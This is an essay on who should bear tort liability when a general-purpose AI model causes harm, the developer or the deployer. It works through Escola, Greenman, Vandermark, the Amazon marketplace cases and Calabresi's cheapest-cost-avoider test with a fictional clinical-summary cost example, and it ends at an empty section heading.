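# Developer or deployer? Escola's cheapest-cost-avoider reasoning and liability for AI harms

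## Who builds, adapts and uses a general-purpose model, and the liability terms

A general-purpose AI model, also known as a foundation model, is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The company that trains the model is its developer. Few businesses could afford to train their own, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most businesses rent or download another company's model and use it with their own customers, patients or job applicants. A business that does so is a deployer. If the model's output injures someone, the victim has at least two potential defendants, the developer and the deployer.

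Suppose a company runs a wellbeing app on another company's model. A user tells the app that he is thinking of suicide and a little later asks the height of a nearby building, which the model gives him. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) uses almost this exchange as an example of an answer that is harmless for most people and dangerous for one. The developer could have tested how often its model makes this mistake and trained it to make fewer. The app company knew that some of its customers were in distress, and could have scanned messages for signs of crisis and brought in a person. Either firm might have prevented the harm, which leaves the question of which should pay for it. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued in 1944 that responsibility for a defective product should rest wherever it most effectively reduces the danger.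 Later writers joined his argument to the idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most cheaply reduce the sum of accident losses and prevention costs. Applying that reasoning to AI requires knowing what each firm could see and what it could change.

### From training data to use

The developer and its data suppliers collect text, most of it from the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. In pre-training, the first stage of training, an algorithm feeds the model the beginning of a sentence, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody further down the chain can see the data as well as the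 developer, and nobody else can change it. Still, the developer knows less about its model than a programmer knows about ordinary software. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software by hand, whereas the weights are a vast array of numbers that nobody chose individually or can simply read, so the developer has to test the model to find out how it responds to, for example, a suicidal user.

It does so during safety training and testing. Developers are the first to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change how it behaves. They show the model examples of good answers, or reward the answers that human reviewers prefer, until it usually refuses requests such as help with making weapons. Between rounds they can test how often the model encourages self-harm, for instance, and train it again if the rate is too high. At this point only the developer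 has the results, which are valuable evidence about the model's general tendencies but weaker evidence about any particular use. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what happens in the world. Ramakrishnan adds that the most effective ways of drawing out a model's abilities, including the dangerous ones, may become clear only after release.

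How much a developer can do after releasing a model depends on the form of the release. With a hosted service, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and other firms' software sends requests through an API. The developer can look for suspicious patterns in the requests, check a customer's age or profession, and cut off a customer. It can also retrain the model when a flaw turns up and give every customer the repair at once. With open weights, the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, states that the developer then cannot watch deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a misuse to its source. A repair to an open model reaches only the firms that choose to install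 it, and the developer can never recall the original.

The developer of an open model may still be a reasonable candidate for liability, even though its power to prevent harm ends early, because it has that power until release and chooses when to release. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that developers of open models should set more cautious thresholds for releasing them. A developer that hosts its model sees requests and answers pass through its servers, but Tse and colleagues note that it still has a narrow view of how customers use the model. For example, a log may contain the question about the building without any sign that it came from a wellbeing app.

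After release, other firms can fine-tune the model for their own purposes. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, report that this typically costs less than 1% of the original training, which helps to explain why so many firms do it. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from just over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. No developer is likely to foresee what all of them will do. The firm that fine-tunes the model picks the new data, knows the purpose, and often knows its trade, such as medicine or finance, far better than the developer does. But it lacks knowledge of how the model was made, and may weaken a safeguard without realising it was there. Williams and colleagues add that a firm holding the weights may be better equipped to find and reduce the risks of its own changes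 than a firm working through an API, so open release gives firms some means of preventing harm as well as control over the model.

Many businesses build a model into a product without changing its weights. Such a business, called an integrator, writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. It can also supply documents for the model to search, connect the model to a payment system or a web browser, and add filters that block certain questions or answers. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, observe that a firm which relies on instructions and document search arguably does not modify the model. This makes it hard to separate building from using, because the product can behave quite differently from the bare model even though the weights are the same. The integrator can see the instructions, documents and tools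 and test them together, which the developer usually cannot do. But the integrator cannot see the training data and, on a hosted service, has no direct access to the weights.

The deployer comes last in the chain, and may have built the product itself or bought it ready-made. It meets the people affected, holds their records, hears their complaints and finds out when an answer turned out badly. It can decide which tasks to give the system, have an employee check the answers before anyone relies on them, or turn the system off. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call such a business a professional user and say that it has the fullest understanding of how it will use the system and of the risks if the system fails. But it may not know about failures that a firm further up the chain has already discovered. Reed and colleagues use the term "recipient"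 for a person who experiences the result without having had any part in producing it. A rejected job applicant, for example, is a recipient and can do very little to prevent the harm.

### What the firms do not tell one another

Differences in knowledge would matter less if every firm passed on what it knew, but Reed and colleagues explain why firms often don't. Firms keep information to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. Sometimes they do not know that they have created a risk. Some risks come from the way two firms' technologies interact, so nobody encounters them until the system is in use. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", from earlier work by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues, for the related problem that a firm sees little of the chain beyond the companies it has contracts with.

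One response is to ask who controlled the layer of the system that failed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which whoever controls a layer can be held responsible for its failures, and a document naming the deployer as owner of the whole system does not by itself make the deployer responsible for layers it cannot control. This works well when the fault can be traced to one layer, as with corrupt training data or a careless system prompt, but less well for the wellbeing app. A model that answers questions about buildings correctly does what most customers want, and an app that invites people to talk about their troubles may also be a good idea. The danger came from combining the two, and both firms had some control over that.

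*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) qualifies the cheapest-cost-avoider idea for cases where several parties can each reduce the harm. If a rule leaves any of them with no liability, that party has an incentive to spend too little on prevention. Both the developer and the deployer may well need to be liable, and the law then needs a way to divide the damages between them.

In some cases the question of developer or deployer does not arise, because one company is both. OpenAI trains, tests and hosts the GPT models, builds them into ChatGPT and offers ChatGPT directly to the public. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access, but OpenAI provides the whole product. If someone sues over a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI gains nothing by arguing that the developer rather than the deployer should be liable, or the reverse. Microsoft's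 Bing chatbot, by contrast, was deployed by Microsoft on OpenAI's GPT-4, so it mattered which company could have prevented a given mistake.

### The liability terms

Most of the claims discussed here fall under tort law, which lets a person recover money for an injury that someone else wrongfully caused. In the United States, tort law is largely state law, and much of it comes from judges' decisions. The definitions below are American and draw on the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023).

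Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person must normally prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the injury by doing so. The defendant is usually liable only for injuries it could reasonably have anticipated. Two firms can both be negligent over the same accident.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness, so a defendant that took every sensible precaution still has to pay. Arguments about what each firm should have done therefore matter much less in court, and the choice of which firm to hold strictly liable becomes more important.

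Products liability law holds those who make or sell a defective product responsible for the injuries it causes. This liability is often strict, meaning the injured person has to show only that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. Courts have justified strict liability partly by reasoning that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than a customer can.

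The law is only partly settled on which of these applies to AI. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, because no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if courts call models products, product liability may not cover many open-weight releases, because the developer gives the model away and there is no commercial sale. Courts also seldom allow negligence claims for purely financial or emotional injury. If a developer's carelessness leads an AI sales agent to defraud a customer, Ramakrishnan thinks the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer or anyone else. The cheapest cost avoider might then not be liable, even if it is easy to identify.

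When two firms are liable, the court needs a rule for sharing the loss. Under proportionate (or several) liability, each firm pays only for its own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole loss from either firm, but *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* notes that the victim can never recover more than the total harm. The firm that paid can usually recover the other firm's share from it.

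Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and a jury puts 30% of the fault on the developer and 70% on the deployer. If both can pay, the developer ends up paying $30,000 and the deployer $70,000 under either proportionate or joint and several liability. If the deployer is insolvent, the victim collects only $30,000, from the developer, under proportionate liability. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays the full $100,000 and has a worthless $70,000 claim against the deployer. The rule decides who bears the risk that a firm in the chain runs out of money, and it can matter more than the jury's view of who was more to blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme version of the same $100,000 loss, in which a rich defendant is 1% at fault, another defendant is 98% at fault, and the victim is 1% at fault. Joint and several liability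 lets the victim collect $99,000 from the rich defendant, who would owe $1,000 under proportionate liability.

Developers of leading models are often much richer than the businesses that use them, so they have more to fear from joint and several liability. But the Law Commission of Ontario points out that the rule applies only after the victim has proved a wrong against that particular defendant, so wealth alone does not make a developer liable. The Commission adds that defendants usually know better than the victim who else contributed to the loss, and that a defendant liable for all of it has a reason to bring the others into the case. That incentive has some value in a supply chain where firms see so little of one another.

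American states use different rules. A January 2020 chart by the law firm White and Williams, *Joint and Several Liability By State*, lists Alabama under joint and several liability, and Alaska and Arizona under liability by share of fault. Some states compromise by making a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, commonly 50% or 51%.

Finally, an indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's liability. The developer and deployer are usually both companies and, as Nguyen and colleagues remark, can agree in advance how to share the risk. If the deployer in the example had promised to indemnify the developer, the developer could pay the victim and then claim the money back from the deployer. The victim is not a party to that contract and can still sue either firm. If the deployer is insolvent, its indemnity is worth no more than its other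 debts.

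## The exploding bottle: Traynor's argument in Escola, 1944

Traynor made his argument in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), a California Supreme Court case brought by Gladys Escola, a waitress. A driver had delivered several cases of Coca-Cola to her restaurant, where they stood behind the counter for at least 36 hours. She was moving the bottles into a refrigerator one at a time when the fourth broke in her hand with a loud pop. The glass made a deep five-inch cut that severed blood vessels, nerves and muscles in her thumb and palm. Another employee threw the pieces away soon afterwards, so nobody could examine them for the trial.

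Escola sued the Coca Cola Bottling Company of Fresno, which had filled and delivered the bottle. One of the company's drivers testified that he had seen other bottles explode but didn't know why. Escola could not show what the company had done wrong, so her lawyers relied on res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the accident. The jury decided in her favour and the company appealed.

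### The bottler and the glassmaker

Chief Justice Gibson wrote the majority opinion. Res ipsa loquitur normally requires that the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury, and that such accidents don't ordinarily happen without negligence. The bottler had lost control of the bottle at least a day and a half before it broke. Gibson thought control at the time of the alleged negligence was enough, as long as Escola could show that nothing had damaged the bottle since. The evidence of careful handling at the restaurant allowed the jury to conclude that nothing had.

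The bottle exploded because it held too much gas, the glass was flawed, or both. Excess gas was easier to blame on the bottler, because only the bottler charged the bottles and overcharging usually means that someone was careless. A flaw in the glass was harder to blame on the bottler, because another company had made the glass. An engineer from Owens-Illinois, the largest maker of glass containers in the United States, called his company's bottle tests "pretty near" infallible. Every three hours, the company took a sample from each mould, about one bottle in 600, and held it at 450 pounds per square inch for a minute. A full Coca-Cola bottle normally held less than 50.

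Gibson concluded that new bottles probably reached the bottler without hidden flaws. But the bottler also refilled old bottles without testing them again. If hidden flaws could develop in use, he wrote, the bottler had a duty to test for them, and if testing was not commercially practicable, it should not reuse the bottles. The jury could therefore infer negligence whether excess gas pressure or flawed glass caused the explosion. The bottler presented evidence that it checked the pressure and looked the bottles over at several stages, but the jury could find this unconvincing.

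The glassmaker's tests thus helped to make the bottler liable. Escola had not sued Owens-Illinois, so the court did not have to consider whether the glassmaker should have made bottles that stood up better to reuse. A business that fine-tunes a tested AI model and deploys it without repeating the tests is in much the same position as the bottler, and Gibson's advice to retest or stop would apply to it fairly directly.

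### Traynor's reasons

Traynor agreed that Escola should win, but he wanted to drop the requirement of negligence. He thought a manufacturer should be liable whenever a defect in its product injures someone, if it sold the product knowing that people would use it without inspecting it. He had several reasons, and they do not all support holding the same firm liable when there are two to choose from.

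Traynor's best-known reason is prevention. Public policy, he wrote, demands that "responsibility be fixed wherever it will most effectively reduce the hazards" of defective products. A manufacturer, unlike the public, can anticipate some hazards and guard against the recurrence of others. Liability also discourages firms from selling dangerous goods.

Traynor also considered who could bear the loss. An injury may ruin the person who suffers it, whereas a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers through the price. This argument applies even if the manufacturer could not have prevented the accident.

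Negligence is also hard to prove. Res ipsa loquitur helps a victim get before a jury, but the manufacturer can answer with evidence of its careful methods, which a waitress who has never seen the inside of a bottling plant cannot refute. Traynor thought that juries which could disregard such evidence were already imposing something close to strict liability under the name of negligence, and he preferred to impose it openly.

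Consumers had also come to rely more on the maker. Mass production had hidden factories and their secret processes from the public, and advertising and trademarks had encouraged buyers to stop checking goods for themselves. Because people now trusted the brand, Traynor thought the company behind it should be responsible for the product.

Finally, Traynor called the existing procedure "needlessly circuitous." A shop that sold unsafe goods was already liable to its customer without proof of carelessness, under a warranty that the law read into the sale, and could then recover its loss from the wholesaler or the manufacturer. Traynor wanted the injured person to be able to sue the manufacturer directly.

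Traynor also thought the manufacturer of a finished product should pay even when a supplier's carelessness left a defect in a component and no inspection could have revealed it. He did not discuss whether the victim could sue the supplier too. He saw less reason to hold the retailer liable than the manufacturer, because a retailer is "but a conduit" for a product that it cannot test.

Traynor argued that the manufacturer should be liable only for the product's safety in normal and proper use, and only for injuries traceable to the product as it reached the market.

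### One manufacturer or another

In *Escola*, Traynor had to choose between a company and a waitress. He argued that the manufacturer could prevent harm better than the public could, but the same would be true of almost any firm in a supply chain. He did not compare the costs of prevention for different firms. He also did not use the phrase "cheapest cost avoider", which first appeared in Calabresi's work around 1967, according to *Thoroughly Modern Tort Theory*.

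Traynor did have to consider two firms fourteen years later, when the California Supreme Court decided *Trust v. Arden Farms Co* (1958). Ruth Trust had cut her wrist when a milk bottle broke as she set it down on a draining board. She sued both the dairy that had filled the bottle and Owens-Illinois, which had made it. The majority rejected both claims, partly because one of her children might have damaged the bottle in the refrigerator. Traynor would have let the claim against the dairy go ahead, and he repeated his sentence about fixing responsibility where it most effectively reduces hazards. But he agreed that the claim against Owens-Illinois should fail. The bottle had survived many months of use by the dairy and its customers, so he inferred that it was sound when it left the glassmaker.

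Traynor chose between the firms by asking when the defect arose, not whether thicker glass would have cost less than throwing old bottles away. With bottles, the two questions will often point to the same firm, since the firm that has a bottle when it goes bad has the best chance of noticing. That is much less true of the wellbeing app whose model tells a suicidal user the height of a building. The model may behave exactly as it did when the developer released it, and there may be no moment at which anything went bad.

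It is also unclear whether the developer or the deployer corresponds to the bottler. If a business builds a model into its own product, adds instructions and documents, and sells the result under its own name, the business looks like the bottler and the developer looks like the glassmaker. On Traynor's view, the business would then be liable even for a hidden flaw in the model. But a deployer that adds little more than a logo and a chat window resembles a retailer that passes on a product it cannot test, which makes the developer the manufacturer.

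Traynor's reasons help a little here, though they don't all favor holding the same firm liable. Prevention supports holding the developer liable when the hazard is common to many uses of the model, and the deployer when the hazard comes from its own customers and instructions.

The difficulty of proof is probably the strongest reason to hold the developer liable. An engineer could explain to a jury how his company tested glass, but a victim would struggle to challenge evidence about a model that its developer cannot fully explain. But the deployer has the system prompt and customer complaints, which the victim cannot see either. If a careless system prompt caused the harm, the difficulty of proof also supports holding the deployer liable.

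Which company customers rely on depends on whose name they know. People who open ChatGPT are trusting OpenAI. Users of the wellbeing app are more likely to trust the app company, and may not know whose model it runs on.

A large developer can spread a loss over far more customers than a small app company can, assuming that insurers will cover the risk. But its customers use the model for very different things, a problem Traynor did not face because Coca-Cola's customers all do roughly the same thing with a bottle. If the developer raises its prices to pay for accidents in wellbeing apps, a firm that uses the model to tidy up meeting notes will pay part of the bill. The app company will then pay less than the full cost of its product, including accidents, and will have less reason to make it safer.

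Suing the manufacturer directly saves a lawsuit only if the manufacturer would have paid in the end anyway. In 1944 claims passed up the chain, from the shop to the manufacturer. If an app company has promised to indemnify the developer, the loss passes down the chain instead, and suing the app company directly saves the extra lawsuit.

A developer could invoke both of Traynor's limits. A general-purpose model has no single normal use, so the developer will say that the deployer put it to an unsuitable use, and the victim will reply that the developer advertised it as suitable for nearly everything. If another firm has fine-tuned an open-weight model, the original developer can also say that the model was different when it reached the market. This defence is weaker for a hosted model that no other firm has fine-tuned, and the developer may even have changed such a model after the deployer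 finished testing it.

### Greenman: the rule becomes law

The California Supreme Court adopted Traynor's rule nineteen years later, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). William Greenman was using a home power tool, a Christmas present from his wife, to turn a piece of wood into a chalice when the wood flew out of the machine and hit him on the forehead. His experts testified that the tool's screws were inadequate and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident. A jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer, which objected that he had waited too long to give the notice that a warranty claim required.

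Traynor, now writing for a unanimous court, replied that Greenman did not need a warranty. A manufacturer is strictly liable in tort if it sells a product knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects, and a defect injures someone. Greenman only had to prove that he was using the tool as intended and that a defect he did not know about had injured him. Traynor cited his earlier opinion and some later writing for the reasons behind the rule, and said its purpose was to make manufacturers bear the cost of injuries, rather than people who are "powerless to protect themselves".

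That statement is about who pays, and it doesn't mention prevention. Sugarman (2020), in *Justice Roger J. Traynor, Pragmatism, and the Current California Supreme Court*, explains some of the background. Traynor's thinking was close to that of Fleming James, a Yale law professor who saw tort law as a kind of social insurance. In the 1940s Social Security paid nothing to disabled workers, and no national scheme paid injured people's medical bills. For someone worried about that gap, getting a business to pay the victim matters more than finding the business that could have prevented the injury most cheaply. People who cite Traynor to support cheapest-cost-avoider reasoning use only part of his argument.

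The rule spread quickly to other states, and it still has critics. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, blames the expansion of liability for soaring insurance rates, vaccine makers leaving the market and swimming pools losing their diving boards, and warns against repeating the experiment with AI. It would be hard to show how much of this Traynor's rule caused, since the essay also complains about medical malpractice and workplace claims. More relevant here is its objection that victims sue the richest plausible defendant rather than the most culpable one. In an AI case, the richest defendant will often be the developer, even if the deployer could have prevented the harm with an hour's work.

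The strict rule is also less strict for a model than it sounds. Escola was hurt by one bad bottle among many good ones, but the customers of a hosted model usually share the same weights, so a dangerous tendency is more like a bad design than a manufacturing error. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes the two tests that California courts use for bad designs. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The second is whether the benefits of the design outweigh its risks, given the cost and feasibility of a safer alternative. Under the second test, a court would have to consider what the developer could have done and at what cost, much as in a negligence case.

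A court might not get that far, because California judges disagree about whether software is a product. SCOCAblog reports that in *K.G.M. v. Meta* the court classified social media platforms as services, so the jury that found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 did so for negligence. In *Neville v. Snap*, the court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and allowed product liability claims against Snapchat to continue.

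### Vandermark: the maker and the retailer

A year after *Greenman*, in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co* (1964), the California Supreme Court considered a case in which the manufacturer and the retailer each had grounds for denying liability. Chester Vandermark had lost control of his six-week-old Ford on a freeway and hit a light post, injuring himself and his sister. His expert thought a fault had made the brakes apply themselves. Ford argued that nobody had proved the car was defective when it left Ford's hands. It had passed through two other dealers before it reached Maywood Bell Ford, which removed the power steering unit and sold the car to Vandermark.

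Traynor, again writing for a unanimous court, rejected the argument. He held that the manufacturer of a finished product cannot avoid liability by tracing the defect to another firm's component. Ford also could not avoid liability by leaving the last inspections and adjustments to its dealers, because it had a duty it could not delegate to see that its cars reached buyers free of dangerous defects.

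He then held the dealer strictly liable too, although twenty years earlier he had called retailers conduits. A retailer may be the only firm the victim can reach. It may also help make the product safe, or be able to press the manufacturer to do so. Because the two firms regularly do business with each other, they can agree on how to share the cost. The dealer's contract with Vandermark limited its warranty to replacing defective parts, but Traynor held that this did not limit its liability in tort.

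The decision's rule about components counts against an app company that blames its model. Its rule about delegation counts against a developer that releases a model with weak safeguards and expects its customers to add filters. The developer could answer that Ford's dealers were finishing Ford's car, while an app company is building its own product. That is a good answer if the developer knows little about the app, but a poor one if it helped design the safeguards or told its customers exactly how to set them up.

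Making both firms liable also avoids having to pick the better defendant at the start. Traynor assumed that the firms could bargain over who finally bears the cost, but a small business that accepts a developer's standard terms online may have no chance to bargain.

### Amazon and other people's batteries

Two California cases about Amazon extended this reasoning to a company that said it was not a seller. In *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (California Court of Appeal, 2020), Angela Bolger had paid $12.30 for a replacement laptop battery from a seller that called itself E-Life. Amazon stored the battery, took her payment, shipped it in an Amazon box and kept $4.87 in fees. The battery exploded a few months later, and Bolger spent two weeks in hospital with burns. Neither the seller, a Hong Kong company, nor another defendant responded to her lawsuit. Serving a third defendant, in mainland China,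 might have taken two or three years.

The court decided that Amazon could be strictly liable, for the reasons Traynor had given for the Ford dealer. Amazon might be the only company the victim could realistically sue. It already put pressure on its sellers by tracking complaints, asking for safety certificates and suspending accounts. It could also pass on the cost of liability, because its contract required sellers to indemnify it and larger sellers to buy insurance that covered it. Amazon argued that the policies behind Traynor's 1944 opinion no longer applied to many modern retail transactions. The judges replied that an intermediate court could not dismantle the state's product liability law, and that they did not want to do so.

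Amazon had done less in *Loomis v. Amazon.com LLC* (2021), a California Court of Appeal case, because the seller arranged its own storage and delivery. Kisha Loomis bought her son a hoverboard from that seller for $370. Amazon had by then found 17 reports of fire or smoke from hoverboards bought through its site. On 10 December 2015 it removed all the third-party hoverboard listings and emailed past buyers, though Loomis did not remember getting the email. Her hoverboard arrived six days later. It caught fire while charging on New Year's Eve, and she burned her hand and foot. The court reversed a judgment in Amazon's favour and sent the case back, without finding that Amazon was liable.

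Justice John Wiley agreed with the result and wrote separately to connect Traynor's argument to Calabresi's. He read all of tort law, including Escola, as an effort to limit both the losses from accidents and the cost of preventing them. He wrote that the bottler could have filled the bottles more carefully, bought stronger ones, tested them more thoroughly or switched to cans. If none of this was worth the money, it could have stopped selling Coca-Cola in bottles. Amazon could likewise stop sales and warn past buyers. It said it already spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on such measures.

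Wiley asked whether Amazon had worthwhile precautions available, not whether the hoverboard's manufacturer had cheaper ones. The manufacturer presumably did, since it could have made a hoverboard that didn't catch fire. His test is therefore easier to satisfy than the name "cheapest cost avoider" suggests, and more than one firm can satisfy it. It still exempts some firms. Wiley accepted that dealers in used machinery should not be strictly liable, because they would have to take every machine apart to find its hidden defects. He also accepted an exemption for finance companies that only fund a purchase and have no influence over the manufacturer.

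The California court relied heavily on Amazon's power over its sellers. A small app company that deploys a model resembles Amazon in being the last company in the chain before the customer, but it has no such power over OpenAI or Google. The developer of a hosted model has more of that power, since it can cut its customers off. Wilson Sonsini's *Are Online Marketplaces Liable for Product Defects?* (2021) reported that, unlike the California court, most jurisdictions to consider marketplace liability had limited liability to the manufacturer and the third-party seller.

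Courts sometimes compare two firms directly. Sharkey (2024) describes a US Supreme Court case about a product that became dangerous once another company's part was added. The majority thought the maker of the product would often be better placed to warn people, while Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, put the duty on the maker of the part. In *T.H. v. Novartis*, which Sugarman discusses, the California Supreme Court allowed a claim against the company that first developed a drug, even though it had sold the rights and another company had made the generic version that caused the harm. Under federal rules, only the brand-name manufacturer could change the warning on its own initiative.

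The developer of a hosted model is in a similar position if the weights need changing. The comparison is weaker for an open model, because a deployer can change the weights itself.

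## Finding the cheapest cost avoider: a clinical note summariser in numbers

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, supplied the comparison of prevention costs that *Escola* lacked and made it central to *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* calls it the most important book on tort theory in half a century.

As a formula, the sum to minimise is:

total cost = spending on prevention + (probability of an accident × the harm it causes)

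The part in brackets is the expected harm. If two firms can take precautions, the spending of both counts.

Calabresi defined the cheapest cost avoider with a thought experiment in which the whole cost of some type of accident falls on an arbitrary person, who can pay others to behave differently. The cheapest cost avoider is the party this person would find it most worthwhile to "bribe".

### What a court has to decide

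*Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972), the Spanish translation of a *Yale Law Journal* article, turned this definition into a test for strict liability. Calabresi and Hirschoff contrasted it with Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, under which the court itself calculates whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability, and finds the defendant negligent if so. Under their test, the court decides only which party was in a better position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. That party pays for the harm, whether or not it should have taken the precaution. If it finds a precaution that costs less than the accidents, it will take it to save money. Otherwise it will pay for the accidents.

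Calabresi and Hirschoff thought this would usually be the easier judgment, because it depends on who knows more about the risks and the alternatives. But the party best able to do the analysis is not always best able to act on it, and the court then has to weigh one advantage against the other. For example, the developer of a medical model may know how often it makes mistakes, while only the clinic can make a doctor reread the notes.

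Their examples involve manufacturers and users but carry over well. In one, a product causes 0.0001% of its users to lose a leg. A clear warning does little for a user who can't tell whether he is at risk, whereas the manufacturer can look for a safer product or a way to identify who is at risk. If the manufacturer sells a reliable test with the product, and the product is a cosmetic with many substitutes, the user is probably now the cheapest cost avoider. But if the product is the only drug that can save the user's life, the test gives him no real choice, and the manufacturer is still better placed to avoid the harm.

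AI developers often warn that their models make mistakes and tell users to check the output. By Calabresi and Hirschoff's reasoning, this warning makes the clinic the cheapest cost avoider only if the clinic can tell which outputs to distrust and has a reasonable alternative to relying on them.

Carelessness doesn't determine who the cheapest cost avoider is either. Even if a worker uses a machine negligently, his employer may know that workers get careless and be able to buy a machine that is harder to misuse. A doctor who signs a summary without reading it is probably careless, but the clinic or the developer may have known that busy doctors do this and could have designed the software to account for it.

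### Five hundred clinics and one model

This example and its figures are fictional. Five hundred clinics use the same general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes. Sometimes a summary leaves out a drug allergy, and the patient receives the drug. The expected harm is $100,000 per clinic per year, or $50 million in total. The developer can halve this harm by spending $2 million a year on further training and testing. Each clinic can pay someone $20,000 a year to compare the summaries with the notes, which removes 80% of whatever harm remains. If all the clinics do this, they spend $10 million a year.

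| Who takes care | Prevention | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $50m | $50m |
| Developer alone | $2m | $25m | $27m |
| Clinics alone | $10m | $10m | $20m |
| Both | $12m | $5m | $17m |

If the law has to choose one side, it should choose the clinics, because the cost of their checks plus the remaining harm is $20 million, against $27 million for the developer. The word "cheapest" can mislead here, because the test compares these totals, not the price of the precautions. The developer's precaution is much cheaper, at 8 cents for every dollar of harm it prevents, against 25 cents for the clinics' checks. Spread across the clinics, it costs only $4,000 each, just as Calabresi and Hirschoff's $100 safety device costs only $10 per accident when it prevents ten equal accidents. But the developer's precaution still leaves $25 million of harm, while the clinics' checks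 leave only $10 million.

The best result, however, is $17 million, which requires care from both the developer and the clinics. Naming only the clinics as the cheapest cost avoider wastes $3 million a year, and naming only the developer wastes $10 million.

One way to get both sides to take care is to hold both strictly liable and divide each loss between them. Say the developer pays a fraction *s* of every loss and the clinic pays the rest, 1 − *s*. Assume that everyone knows the figures, each firm minimises its own costs, and the firms don't rearrange the liability by contract.

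Start with the developer. If the clinics are already checking, the developer's work reduces the total harm from $10 million to $5 million. The developer saves its share of that $5 million and spends $2 million, so it will do the work only if

*s* × $5m ≥ $2m, which means *s* ≥ 40%.

If the developer has done its work, each clinic faces $50,000 of expected harm, and checking removes $40,000 of it. The clinic saves its share of the $40,000 and spends $20,000, so it will check only if

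(1 − *s*) × $40,000 ≥ $20,000, which means *s* ≤ 50%.

Both sides therefore take care only when the developer's share is between 40% and 50%. Below 40%, the clinics check and the developer does nothing, for a total of $20 million. Above 50%, the developer does its work and the clinics stop checking, for a total of $27 million. The range is narrow because each side pays the full cost of its own precaution but saves only its own share of the harm it prevents. A court that wasn't sure of the right division should err towards a larger share for the clinics in this case, since giving the developer too small a share wastes $3 million and too large a share wastes $10 million.

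A court that knew all these figures could instead hold each firm negligent for skipping a worthwhile precaution, but it would then be making the cost-benefit calculation that Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted courts to avoid.

### When checking hardly works

In a second case, the model summarises a patient's entire medical history, hundreds of pages long, and sometimes leaves out an important test result from years ago. Someone who spends a few minutes on each summary will rarely notice, and reading the whole history would defeat the purpose of the summary. The clinics' $20,000 therefore removes only 10% of the remaining harm, while the other figures stay the same.

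If only the clinics take care, they spend $10 million and $45 million of harm remains, for a total of $55 million, which is worse than doing nothing. If both sides take care, the total is $34.5 million. If only the developer takes care, the total is $27 million, so the best arrangement is for the developer to do its work and the clinics to skip these checks.

Making the clinics liable would no longer lead them to check, because each would spend $20,000 to prevent at most $10,000 of harm. The developer will do its work if it bears at least 8% of the loss, since 8% of the $25 million it prevents is $2 million, which is what the work costs. If the law puts the whole loss on the clinics, nobody takes precautions and the harm stays at $50 million, unless some clinics stop using the software.

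The firms and the model are the same in both cases, yet the clinics are the better single choice for the missing allergy and the developer is the better choice for the missing test result. The cheapest cost avoider therefore depends on the particular harm, and it makes little sense to ask whether it is developers or deployers in general. For some harms, such as the missing allergy, any answer that names only one party will be wrong.

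### Firms that don't know each other's costs

The calculation assumed the firms knew each other's costs. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, studied what happens when they don't. They looked at accidents that either of two parties could prevent but only one should, as when someone is drowning in a river with a bystander on each bank. If neither bystander knows how hard the rescue would be for the other, neither can predict whom a court would hold responsible. Each also benefits if the other acts, because nobody gets sued after a successful rescue. Both therefore do too little, which Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call the "tragedy of common safety".

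They found that dividing the loss in fixed proportions generally doesn't solve this problem. Fines do better, because a party that skips a required precaution pays the fine even if no accident follows. They admit that they assume an ideal regulator. Another remedy is to let the party that takes the precaution recover some of the precaution's cost from the other party.

A developer and a clinic have a contract and could tell each other what they are doing, but firms in the AI supply chain often don't share this information. If the developer assumes that the clinics read the notes, and the clinics assume that the developer has tested for missing allergies, they are not much better off than bystanders who can't communicate.

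### When a rule for one firm lets the other relax

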